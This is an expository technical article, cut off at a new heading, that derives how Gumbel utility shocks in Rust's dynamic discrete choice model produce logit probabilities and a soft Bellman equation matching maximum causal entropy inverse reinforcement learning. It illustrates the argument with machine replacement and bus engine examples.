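# From extreme-value utility shocks to the soft Bellman equation: why Rust's dynamic choice model and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning coincide

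## Why does a model of optimal choice need randomness?

Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. DDC models come from econometrics, where John Rust published a founding study in 1987 on the replacement of bus engines. IRL comes from machine learning, where Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. In both, a person repeatedly picks an action from a short list, and each action changes the situation they face next. The analyst assumes that the person is pursuing some long-run goal.

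*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields in its title and shows that they independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. If people always made the best choice, their behaviour would be more predictable than any real record shows, so both fields have to add randomness to their models. They add it in different places.

### A machine that wears out

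Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability p(s'|s,a) that the next state is s', and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

An owner has a machine that is new, used or worn. Running it for a month costs 0 when it is new, 1 when it is used and 3 when it is worn. Each month the owner either keeps the machine or replaces it at a price of 4. A machine that is kept ages by one step, unless it is already worn, in which case it stays worn. A replacement runs as new for that month and starts the next month as used. Rewards are the negatives of these costs. The discount factor is β = 0.9, so a cost of 1 next month counts as much as a cost of 0.9 today.

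A policy is a rule for choosing. (Economists usually reserve the word for what governments do. Here it has the machine-learning sense.) Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, and a stochastic policy spreads it. The owner wants the policy with the largest expected value of

r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + …

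Comparing whole policies one by one would be hopeless in a large problem. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming replaces the comparison with a recursion. Let V(s) be the value of standing in state s and choosing optimally from then on. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ],

where the sum runs over next states s'. This is the hard Bellman equation, "hard" because it contains a true maximum. The expression in brackets is the choice-specific value Q(s,a): take action a now, behave optimally afterwards. The equation has exactly one solution. Put any guess for V into the right-hand side, and the largest error across states shrinks at least by the factor β, so repeating the step drives every starting guess to the same place.

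For the owner, the solution is as follows.

| State | Q(s, keep) | Q(s, replace) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −21.79 | −25.79 | keep |
| Used | −24.21 | −25.79 | keep |
| Worn | −26.21 | −25.79 | replace |

So the owner replaces the machine when it is worn and not before. Keeping a worn machine for one more month saves the price of 4 today, but the owner pays the running cost of 3 and still has to buy the replacement next month, for a net cost of 0.42.

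### The zero-probability problem

The optimal solution here involves no randomness. If the owner tossed a coin in the worn state, the expected value would be an average of −26.21 and −25.79, which is below the larger value. Randomising does no harm only when two actions tie exactly. In the example, they tie only at a replacement price of 4.8. Below that price the owner always replaces a worn machine, and above it the owner keeps the machine for good. Theorists call the optimal policy *generically* deterministic because ties exist, but almost any change in the numbers breaks them.

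Suppose an analyst knows everything except the replacement price and has a record of 100 months that began with a worn machine. The owner replaced it in 90 of those months and kept it in 10. The standard way to estimate the price is maximum likelihood, which computes the probability of the observed choices at each candidate price by multiplying together the π(a|s) of every month, then picks the price that makes the product largest. At any price below 4.8, replacing is always optimal, so the ten months of keeping have probability zero, and so does the whole record. At any price above 4.8, keeping is always optimal, so the ninety replacements have probability zero. At exactly 4.8 the owner is indifferent, and the theory allows any frequency of replacement. Even if only one choice had differed from the rest, the likelihood would be zero at every price except 4.8, so its slope can't guide the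 analyst's search for the best price.

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, using monthly records he supplied on 162 buses from the end of 1974 to May 1985. The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, the actions are to keep or replace the engine, and operating costs rise with mileage. In the simplest version of the model, the optimal policy is to always replace an engine above some threshold mileage and never below it. The recorded replacements took place at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so a single threshold cannot explain them.

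Different thresholds for different bus models can't explain the spread in replacement mileages, because Rust's breakdown by bus type shows that no single threshold fits even one type. Among the 1975 GMC buses, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages between 121,300 and 387,300, while five buses of the same type had passed 310,000 miles with no replacement when the records ended.

Rust rejected adding an error term to the optimal decision rule as internally inconsistent. In the theory, a person solves an optimisation problem, but in the statistical model the same person deviates from the solution at random, for no reason that the theory contains. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, does something similar. It computes Q from the hard Bellman equation and then makes better actions more probable than worse ones. Rawat and Rust point out that this treats random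 choice as optimisation error, because the person plans as though all future choices will be perfect and then makes imperfect ones.

### Payoffs that the analyst does not see

The econometric solution is to assume that the person chooses optimally using information that the analyst lacks. Zurcher knew things that the odometer readings did not show, perhaps that an engine had started to sound wrong or that the workshop was full that week. So Rust let the reward of each action be r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person sees before choosing and the analyst never sees. The true state is then the pair (s,ε), and the person's policy on that larger state is still deterministic. The analyst, who sees only s, has to average over the shocks, which gives a probability π(a|s) strictly between 0 and 1.

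Daniel McFadden had already applied this idea to one-off choices in 1973. His random utility model gave each option an observed part and an unobserved part and derived choice probabilities from the two. Rust put such shocks inside a dynamic problem in his 1987 paper and in another in 1988. In both models, it is convenient to assume that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, because averaging over them then has an exact formula.

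A dynamic model has to account for future shocks as well as today's. In the machine example, an owner with shocks keeps a worn machine whenever ε(keep) exceeds ε(replace) by more than the gap between the two values. That gap is no longer 0.42, because the owner expects new shocks next month too, and being able to choose after seeing them has value. Every future value has to include this, so V and Q change. Rust's consistency requirement therefore changes the Bellman equation as well as the choice rule.

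Unseen shocks also help the analyst estimate costs. In the threshold model, the data can reveal only one number about costs, the threshold mileage, so the analyst can estimate at most one cost parameter. With unseen shocks, the probability of replacement can rise with mileage in many different ways, and its shape gives information about several parameters, including the price of replacement.

### Policies that are random themselves

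Machine learning reached randomness from two directions, and neither involves hidden payoffs.

Early inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. That condition is too weak by itself, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. A refinement required the demonstrated behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no reward meets this requirement, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the model captures only part of what the demonstrator responds to. The second reason also applies in Rust's model, where Zurcher responds to factors that the researcher doesn't observe.

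Their alternative builds on a 2004 proposal by Pieter Abbeel and Ng. It describes behaviour by feature counts, the totals of whatever the reward depends on. For the machine owner, these could be the number of replacements and the number of months with a worn machine. If the reward is linear in the features, any policy with the same expected counts as the demonstrator earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. But according to *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), when behaviour is imperfect, "usually no truly optimal policy" will match its counts. Many stochastic policies do match them. An owner who skips a due replacement at random one time in ten and an owner who skips every tenth one on schedule have much the same totals over a long record.

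Both papers choose among the candidates by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle is to take the most even distribution that fits the known facts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey call it "the least committed" one. In the owner's case, the schedule adds an assumption that the totals do not require. The 2010 paper also corrects the earlier one's treatment of uncertain transitions. The randomness reflects how little the analyst is willing to assume, and it need not describe the demonstrator's thinking.

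The other direction came from reinforcement learning proper, where the reward is known and an algorithm has to learn good behaviour by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates Q(s,a) from experience and provably converges only if it tries every action in every state again and again. A deterministic optimal policy never tries the alternatives. So the property that ruins Zurcher's likelihood also gets in the way of learning. In soft Q-learning, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2017, the agent receives a bonus for keeping its own choices spread out. Each period it earns

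r(s,a) + σ × (entropy of its choice probabilities in state s),

and the weight σ sets how much spreading is worth. At σ = 0 this is the ordinary problem with its deterministic solution. As σ grows without limit, the best policy approaches equal probability for every action. For anything in between, every action keeps some probability. Rawat and Rust are sceptical of the bonus as an account of people, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. For an algorithm that has to explore, the question does not come up.

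### What the reward is for

The fields also use the estimated reward for different purposes. Economists want to predict behaviour under conditions that have not yet occurred, and to say who would gain or lose. A table of how often Zurcher replaced engines at each mileage describes his past behaviour, but economists need estimates of his costs to predict what he would do if engines cost twice as much. Rust ended his paper by using such estimates to derive a demand curve for replacement engines.

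The Danish car market is a larger case. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data can't be extrapolated to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners, then computed how the market would change under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

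In machine learning, the reward is mostly a means of training an agent. Chess comes with a reward (win, lose or draw), but nobody knows how to write one down for scrambling an egg, so engineers infer it from people who can do it. Ng and Russell also wanted to model human and animal learning, but applications have tended towards engineering. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their 2008 model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states. On trips not used for training, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a rule that predicts the fastest route. Google later inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and Rawat and Rust report a 16 to 24% improvement in the quality of the recommended routes.

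A reward that differs from the drivers' real one is acceptable to an engineer if it produces good routes, but it can lead an economist to the wrong answer about who gains from a tax change.

### The claim

The two vocabularies overlap almost entirely, so one set of symbols works for both. From here on, Q and V include the effect of the shocks or of the entropy bonus.

| Symbol | Meaning | In econometrics | In machine learning |
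|---|---|---|---|
| π(a\|s) | probability of action a, given the observed state s | conditional choice probability | stochastic policy |
| Q(s,a) | reward of a plus the discounted expected value of what follows, without today's shock | choice-specific value | soft Q-value |
| V(s) | value of being in state s, before today's shocks are known | integrated value | soft value |
| ε(a) | payoff of action a that only the agent sees | unobserved state variable | no counterpart |
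| σ | one positive number | scale of the shocks | temperature, the weight on entropy |

Suppose two agents face the same Markov decision process with finitely many actions. One sees Gumbel utility shocks with mean zero and scale σ, drawn anew for each action in each period, and always chooses the best action. The other sees no shocks but earns an entropy bonus with weight σ. The claim is that both agents have the same Q, V and π, all of which follow from the Bellman equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum. The policy with maximum causal entropy among those that match a demonstrator's feature counts satisfies the same equation, for a reward that is linear in the features. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two agents match for σ = 1, so no amount of data on states, actions and next states can distinguish them.

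## How do Gumbel shocks give logit probabilities and a log-sum-exp value?

Suppose for now that a person chooses once from finitely many actions. Each action a has a fixed value Q(a), which the analyst knows, and a shock ε(a), which only the person sees. The person picks the action with the largest sum Q(a) + ε(a). The analyst wants to find the probability of each action and the person's expected value of the largest sum before seeing the shocks.

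For most shock distributions, the choice probabilities and the expected maximum value are integrals that have to be computed numerically. If the shocks are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, both have short formulas, and so does the average shock of the chosen action. In a dynamic problem, Q(a) becomes Q(s,a), and the same formulas hold in each state if the shocks meet some further conditions.

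### The Gumbel distribution

The Gumbel distribution with location m and scale σ has the cumulative distribution function

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/σ)),

which is the probability that a draw is at most x. It contains two exponentials, one inside the other. Kang's lecture note, which proves the results below for σ = 1, misprints the function with a single exponential, as exp(−(x − m)). That expression falls as x grows and is greater than 1 whenever x is below m, so it can't be a probability. The note's density, mean and proofs are correct.

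The curve peaks at its location m, and a larger scale σ stretches it. With σ = 1 and a mean of zero, about one draw in 36 is above 3, but only about one in 79,000 is below −3.

The Gumbel distribution has several other names, including "type-I extreme value" and "double exponential". *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago course handout, still uses the older name "Weibull", which statisticians now use for a different distribution.

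To find the mean, let Z = exp(−(ε − m)/σ). Z is greater than z exactly when ε is less than m − σ log z, and F gives that event the probability exp(−z). So Z follows the standard exponential distribution, the usual model for the waiting time until a random event, and

ε = m − σ log Z.

The mean of log Z is −γ_E, where γ_E ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant, so a Gumbel shock has mean m + σγ_E. Its variance is π²σ²/6, where π is the number 3.14159…, not a choice probability.

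### The largest sum is Gumbel too

Let M be the largest of the sums Q(a) + ε(a). Adding Q(a) to a Gumbel shock only moves its location from m to m + Q(a), so

P(Q(a) + ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m − Q(a))/σ)).

M is at most x exactly when every sum is at most x. Because the shocks are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(M ≤ x) = Π exp(−exp(−(x − m − Q(a))/σ)).

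A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−Σ exp(−(x − m − Q(a))/σ)).

Every term of the sum contains the factor exp(−(x − m)/σ). Taking it outside leaves S = Σ exp(Q(a)/σ):

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−S exp(−(x − m)/σ)).

Now define L = σ log S, so that S = exp(L/σ), and move this factor inside the inner exponential:

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m − L)/σ)).

This is the Gumbel function again, with the same scale σ and with location m + L. The mean of a Gumbel variable is its location plus σγ_E, so

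E[M] = L + m + σγ_E, where L = σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ).

L is the log-sum-exp of the values. The sum S is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, where K is the number of actions. Taking logs and multiplying by σ gives

max Q(a) ≤ L ≤ max Q(a) + σ log K.

L equals its upper bound when all the values are equal. As σ shrinks to zero, the two bounds meet and L approaches the ordinary maximum.

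### The logit integral

The person picks action a when Q(a) + ε(a) takes some value x and every other sum falls below x. Let F_b be the cumulative function of Q(b) + ε(b) and f_a the density of Q(a) + ε(a). Adding up over all x gives

π(a) = ∫ f_a(x) Π_{b≠a} F_b(x) dx.

The derivative of F_a is the density

f_a(x) = (1/σ) exp(−(x − m − Q(a))/σ) F_a(x).

This density contains F_a(x), the one factor missing from the product over b ≠ a. With it, the product runs over all the actions and equals P(M ≤ x), so

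π(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) ∫ (1/σ) exp(−(x − m)/σ) exp(−S exp(−(x − m)/σ)) dx.

Substitute t = exp(−(x − m)/σ). As x runs from −∞ to ∞, t runs from ∞ down to 0, and dt = −(t/σ) dx. The integral becomes

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) ∫₀^∞ exp(−St) dt = exp(Q(a)/σ) / S.

With S written out, this is

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ).

Economists call this the logit formula, and in machine learning it is the softmax. The location m has dropped out, because it raises every sum equally. Adding the same number to every Q(a) has no effect on the probabilities either, and neither does multiplying all the values and σ by the same positive number. Choice frequencies can therefore reveal only the differences between values, measured in units of σ:

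log(π(a)/π(b)) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/σ.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves the formula with exponential variables instead. Since ε(a) = m − σ log Z(a), the sum Q(a) + ε(a) equals m − σ log T(a), where T(a) = Z(a)/exp(Q(a)/σ). The action with the smallest T(a) therefore has the largest sum. T(a) is like the time at which an alarm clock for a rings, if the clock rings at an average rate of exp(Q(a)/σ) per unit of time. These rates add up to S. The probability that a's clock rings first is its share of the total rate, exp(Q(a)/σ)/S, which is the logit formula.

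### The shock of the chosen action

Before the integration over x, the integrand is the density of two events together: the largest sum equals x, and the person picks a. Multiplying and dividing by S splits it into two factors:

[exp(Q(a)/σ) / S] × [(S/σ) exp(−(x − m)/σ) exp(−S exp(−(x − m)/σ))].

The left-hand factor is π(a), and the right-hand factor is the density of M. Because the joint density is the product of these two factors, the largest sum is independent of which action attains it. In the race, the time of the first ring gives no information about which action's clock rang.

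It follows that the average of Q(a) + ε(a), over the occasions on which the person picks a, is the same number for every action, namely E[M]. Subtracting Q(a) leaves the average shock:

E[ε(a) | the person picks a] = L − Q(a) + m + σγ_E.

The logit formula implies that σ log π(a) = Q(a) − L, so

E[ε(a) | the person picks a] = −σ log π(a) + m + σγ_E.

Kang reaches the same identity by another route, treating the best of the remaining actions as a single Gumbel rival to a.

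The formulas are simplest if the shocks have mean zero, which requires m = −σγ_E.

| Quantity | Any location m | Mean-zero shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of M | Gumbel, location m + L, scale σ | Gumbel, location L − σγ_E, scale σ |
| Mean of M | L + m + σγ_E | L |
| Probability of a | exp(Q(a)/σ)/S | the same |
| Mean shock of a when the person picks it | −σ log π(a) + m + σγ_E | −σ log π(a) |

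Rust (1985) used mean-zero shocks with σ = 1 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, as did Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. Other authors set m = 0 and keep γ_E in their formulas. This constant is harmless in a single choice but accumulates when choices repeat.

The average shock of a chosen action, given in the last row of the table, depends only on the action's probability. It is large for unlikely actions, because the person takes them only when something the analyst can't see strongly favours them. Suppose a model of Harold Zurcher's decisions gives a 1% probability to replacing an engine at some low mileage. When he does replace one at that mileage, his average shock is −σ log 0.01, or about 4.6σ. Averaging −σ log π(a) over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives σ times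 the entropy of the choice, which is where the entropy bonus comes from.

### An example with three actions

Suppose σ = 1, the shocks have mean zero, and the three values are 1, 0 and −1. Then S = 2.718 + 1 + 0.368 = 4.086, and L = log 4.086 = 1.408.

| Action | Q(a) | exp(Q(a)) | π(a) | Mean shock when chosen | Q(a) plus that shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
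| Second | 0 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 1.408 | 1.408 |
| Third | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 2.408 | 1.408 |

The expected maximum is 1.408. A person who ignored the shocks and always took the first action would get 1 on average, so seeing the shocks before choosing is worth 0.408.

The last column is the same for all three actions, even though the first action is worth two units more than the third before the shocks. The person picks the third action only when its shock is large enough to overcome that disadvantage. Its shock averages 2.408 in the 9% of cases where the person picks it and −0.238 in the others, so its overall mean is still zero.

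With σ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the expected maximum falls to 1.071. With σ = 2, they are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the expected maximum rises to 2.361. Larger shocks make the choice harder for the analyst to predict, but they raise its expected value to the person, who sees which action is unusually good before choosing.

### The slope of the expected maximum

If Q(a) rises slightly, the expected maximum rises by π(a) times the increase. For Gumbel shocks this takes one line of calculus:

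∂L/∂Q(a) = σ × (1/S) × (1/σ) exp(Q(a)/σ) = π(a).

In the example, raising the second value from 0 to 0.1 increases the expected maximum from 1.408 to 1.433, a gain of 0.0254. A linear approximation using the initial slope gives 0.1 × 0.245 = 0.0245. The actual gain is slightly larger because the second action becomes more probable as its value rises.

The result holds for any shocks with finite means and a continuous distribution, not only Gumbel shocks. When Q(a) rises by a small amount δ, the maximum rises by exactly δ if the person was already picking a, and doesn't change if another action was ahead by more than δ. If another action was ahead by less than δ, the maximum rises by less than δ, and the probability of this case goes to zero with δ. So the average increase, divided by δ, approaches the probability of picking a.

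Rust credits this result to Williams (1977) and to Daly and Zachary (1979), and takes the name "social surplus function" for the expected maximum from McFadden. In Rust's economic interpretation, consumers differ only in their shocks, and improving one option by a small amount for everyone raises total welfare by that amount times the fraction of consumers who choose the option.

The theorem let Rust solve the dynamic problem before committing himself to any distribution. His conditional choice probabilities are the slopes of the social surplus function, evaluated at the long-run values of the actions, and the logit formula is the special case with Gumbel shocks. He lists other properties of the function too. It is convex, and adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the expected maximum. (He also calls it linearly homogeneous, meaning that doubling every value doubles the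 result. That is true only if the shocks double as well: when all the values are zero, doubling them changes nothing, yet the expected maximum of mean-zero shocks is positive.)

The logit formula is also smooth, so an analyst can calculate how the probabilities respond to the values. Raising Q(a) increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a))/σ and, for each other action b, lowers π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b)/σ. These rates are all nonzero when σ is finite and there are at least two actions. The machine owner's record therefore has a positive likelihood at every replacement price, and the slope of that likelihood shows which direction improves the estimate.

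### Why the Gumbel and not the normal?

The derivations work because the maximum of independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is also Gumbel. The analyst can therefore combine any number of actions into one and apply the same formula again. The normal distribution lacks this property. The larger of two independent standard normal draws has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682 and is skewed to the right, so comparing it with a third normal draw requires a different formula.

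Normal shocks give the probit model. Rust points out that this model requires numerical integration, which takes a lot of computation under maximum likelihood because the whole dynamic problem has to be solved again for each candidate set of parameters. In 1985 he argued for the extreme-value family partly because computer time was expensive, and he suggested moving to more general distributions if its price fell far enough.

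Extreme-value theory gives a more substantive reason to use the Gumbel. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928 that the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can follow only three kinds of distribution in the limit. The Gumbel is one of them, and it is the limit for normal and exponential draws, among others. A Gumbel shock is therefore a reasonable approximation if each action on the analyst's list is really the best of many variants that only the person can tell apart. For example, "replace the engine" could stand for many possible days and mechanics. The formula can be used without this assumption, and for a choice between two actions the shape of the shocks makes little difference. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book included a table showing that the logit and normal models give nearly identical predictions in that case.

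### Luce's axiom and the converse

Psychologists had both the random utilities and the choice rule before economists did. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare objects through random, normally distributed inner impressions. Luce's book started from a rule about choice probabilities, with no hidden variables. Under his choice axiom, the probability of picking an item from a smaller menu is its probability on the full menu divided by the total probability of the items that remain. If we drop the third action from the example, the first action's probability becomes 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731, and the odds between the first two actions are still 2.718 to 1. Luce called this feature independence from irrelevant alternatives.

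Luce proved that choice probabilities satisfy his axiom exactly when each item i has a positive number v(i) such that the probability of choosing i from a menu is v(i) divided by the sum of v over the menu. Setting v(i) = exp(Q(i)/σ) gives the logit formula. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley then showed that Thurstone's model satisfies Luce's axiom on every menu if its impressions are Gumbel instead of normal.

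McFadden brought the formula into econometrics with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), which first circulated as a Berkeley working paper. Later authors date it to 1973 or 1974. He also proved a converse: if the shocks are independent and identically distributed, the Gumbel is the only distribution that leads to Luce's axiom. Both his proof and one that Yellott had found separately needed a technical assumption about the distribution.

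Yellott (1977) removed the extra assumptions and worked out how much an experimenter would have to observe to identify the Gumbel. Choices between pairs are not enough, because another distribution gives the same probabilities, though its description takes up a page and Yellott doubted that anyone would want to build a theory on it. Only the Gumbel gives logit probabilities for choices among three objects and every pair drawn from them. Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, found other pairs of shock distributions with different shapes that no experiment with three objects can tell apart. This refuted a conjecture in his 1977 paper but did not affect its result for the Gumbel.

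This uniqueness holds only if the experimenter varies the menu and the shocks are independent with a common distribution. Adding the same random term to every option changes the distribution of the shocks but not the choices. A single menu cannot identify the shape of the distribution, because independent normal shocks with slightly different option values could reproduce the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 exactly. Zurcher faced the same two options every month, so the theorem gives no reason to think that his shocks were Gumbel, and Rust had to assume it.

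Yellott also found a weaker premise than Luce's axiom that still leads to the Gumbel. If someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered k identical servings of each, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. This holds with Gumbel shocks because the utility of the best of k identical servings has the same distribution as that of a single serving plus σ log k, so all three drinks gain equally. With normal shocks, the best of k draws varies less as k grows, so differences between the drinks matter more and the favourite's share rises. Yellott proved that, among models with independent, identically distributed shocks, only the Gumbel keeps the choice probabilities unchanged for every k.

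The same arithmetic gives a worse answer when only one drink is duplicated. Suppose a person likes coffee and tea equally. Adding a second, identical cup of coffee to the options raises the logit probability of choosing coffee from 1/2 to 2/3, because the model gives the new cup a separate shock, even though a real second cup would have the same unobserved appeal as the first.

McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* addresses this problem for housing, where two similar homes in the same neighbourhood are likely to share features that the analyst can't observe. It uses a family of extreme-value distributions in which the shocks can be correlated. For σ = 1 and m = 0, the expected maximum is log G + γ_E, where G is a function of the numbers exp(Q(a)) that satisfies certain conditions. If G is their sum, the result is the logit model. Other choices of G can group similar options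 together, and the derivative of the expected maximum with respect to Q(a) is still the probability of choosing a.

In one of his examples, one community has one house and another has two similar houses. An index between 0 and 1 measures how similar the unobserved features of those two houses are. If all three houses have equal values and the index is 0, each is chosen with probability 1/3. The probability of choosing the single house rises to 0.414 at an index of 0.5 and approaches 1/2 as the index approaches 1. Over the same range, the expected maximum utility, minus γ_E and the common value, falls from log 3 toward log 2, its value with only one house in each community.

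## Which assumptions carry these formulas into a dynamic problem?

The logit and log-sum-exp formulas take the value of each action as known. When choices repeat, the analyst first has to find these values by solving a Bellman equation that contains the shocks. Rust's 1985 working paper, an early version of an article he published in 1988, sets out the assumptions under which the shocks drop out of this equation.

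### The full problem

Each month the person sees a pair (s, ε), where ε lists the shocks to all the actions, and then picks an action. The next pair (s', ε') follows a probability density p(s',ε'|s,ε,a), which may depend on everything the person saw and did. Let u(s,ε,a) be the payoff, with no assumption yet about how the shocks enter it. The value of the pair is then

V(s,ε) = max over a of [ u(s,ε,a) + β E[V(s',ε') | s,ε,a] ],

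where E averages over the next pair. This is a hard Bellman equation on a larger state.

Rust gives two reasons why nobody can use it directly. One is its size. The shocks are continuous and unbounded, so a computer has to replace them with a grid. Rust sorted bus mileage into 90 bands, and Zurcher had two actions, each with its own shock, so a rough grid of 50 points per shock would turn 90 states into 225,000.

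The other reason is that the analyst has to integrate twice over an unknown function. Solving the equation requires averaging V(s',ε') over next month's shocks. Finding the probability that Zurcher replaces an engine then requires averaging over this month's shocks, and which of those shocks lead him to replace it depends on the function just computed.

The standard theorems don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists here, because they assume bounded payoffs and a Gumbel shock can take any value. Rust's first theorem replaces boundedness with a limit on how fast the largest absolute payoff available can grow. Its value today, plus the discounted sum of the highest expected values it could have in each later month under any choice of actions, must be finite from every starting pair. If r is bounded and the shocks always come from the same Gumbel distribution, the sum is finite, because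 the expected payoffs have the same ceiling every month. If the expected payoffs could grow by 12% a month with β = 0.9, each term would be 1.008 times the previous one and the sum would be infinite.

Under this condition and some continuity requirements, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair (s,ε) and does not change over time. V(s,ε) is finite for every pair but unbounded, since a huge shock today means a huge value. The usual proof that repeated substitution converges requires a bounded function. In 1975, Steven Lippman showed how to extend the proof to unbounded functions by giving less weight to errors in extreme states, but computing V still requires the grid and the double integration.

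### Additive separability

The first assumption is that the payoff has the form r(s,a) + ε(a), with a separate shock for each action. The expression inside the maximum becomes

r(s,a) + ε(a) + β E[V(s',ε') | s,ε,a].

A shock of 1 raises this month's payoff by 1 in every state. The static derivation relied on this property, because adding Q(a) to a Gumbel shock changes only the location of the distribution.

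Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin's 1997 model of the careers of young American men lacks this property. According to Llull's *Dynamic discrete choice models*, each man chooses every year between school, staying at home and three kinds of work. The payoff of a job is the wage, which is an exponential function of schooling, experience and a shock. A shock of 0.2 therefore raises any wage by about 22%, which is $4,400 for a man who would otherwise earn $20,000 and $11,100 for one who would otherwise earn $50,000. Because the increase depends on the state, no fixed amount ε(a) can represent the shock.

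Relabelling can restore the additive form if r(s,a) is the average wage for a man with a given education and experience, and the new shock is the difference between his actual wage and that average. Rust's main theorem permits this, because it allows the distribution of the shocks to depend on s. But the new shocks are more spread out for men with higher average wages, and they can't fall below minus the average wage, so they are not Gumbel shocks with a common scale. Additive separability is therefore a mild assumption that becomes strong when combined with the Gumbel distribution.

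### Conditional independence

Today's shocks are still inside the expectation, where they affect the forecast of next month's value. Rust removes them with the assumption that he numbers (A6), which splits the transition density into two factors:

p(s',ε'|s,ε,a) = g(ε'|s') p(s'|s,a).

Here g(ε'|s') is the density of next month's shocks given next month's observed state. Under this factorisation, next month's mileage may depend on this month's mileage and on whether Zurcher replaced the engine, but not on whether the engine sounded wrong this month. Whether an engine sounds wrong next month may depend on its mileage then, but not on how it sounds now.

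With this assumption, averaging over the next pair takes two steps: average over the shocks for a given next state, then over the next states. Shum, in *Lecture notes*, derives Rust's equation in this order. The result is

E[V(s',ε') | s,ε,a] = Σ p(s'|s,a) ∫ V(s',ε') g(ε'|s') dε'.

Today's ε does not appear on the right-hand side. The integral is the average value of state s' before its shocks are known, which is the integrated value V(s'). So the choice-specific value is a function of s and a alone,

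Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'),

and the Bellman equation for the full problem becomes

V(s,ε) = max over a of [ Q(s,a) + ε(a) ].

This has the same form as the one-off choice. Averaging both sides over the shocks in state s gives

V(s) = ∫ max over a of [ Q(s,a) + ε(a) ] g(ε|s) dε.

The equations for Q(s,a) and V(s) contain no other unknowns, so the analyst can solve them without storing a value for any particular shock.

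Rust's main theorem uses a slightly different unknown, the expected value of next month after taking action a in state s. He calls it EV(s,a), and it equals Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'). Substituting the equations above gives

EV(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) ∫ max over a' of [ r(s',a') + ε'(a') + β EV(s',a') ] g(ε'|s') dε'.

Exactly one bounded function solves this equation, for the same reason that the hard Bellman equation has one solution. EV is bounded even though V(s,ε) is not, because averaging over the shocks removes the extreme values. For this, Rust assumes that r is bounded and that the average size of the shocks has a common upper bound across states. In Zurcher's case, a replaced engine has the same expected future value as one with no miles on it, so the unknown function consists of 90 numbers. An IBM PC computed them in about a minute in Rust's 1987 study.

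Conditional independence also simplifies the likelihood. The probability of a whole record, given its first month, is the product over the later months of

π(a_t|s_t) × p(s_t|s_{t−1},a_{t−1}),

where the subscript t numbers the months. The second factor does not involve costs, so Rust could estimate how mileage accumulates from the odometer readings alone, without solving any dynamic problem, and then estimate the costs from the choices.

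Rust remarks that a weaker assumption, (A6'), would be enough, requiring only that the density of the next pair not depend on today's shocks. Next month's shocks may then depend on this month's state and action as well as on next month's state. For example, a newly rebuilt engine could have early faults that an engine with the same mileage and no recent rebuild would not have. The proof still works because today's ε remains absent from the right-hand side, but the choice probabilities now depend on last month's state and action too. Adding last month's state and action to the observed state restores (A6). Rust kept the stronger version to simplify the notation.

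### A fault that lasts

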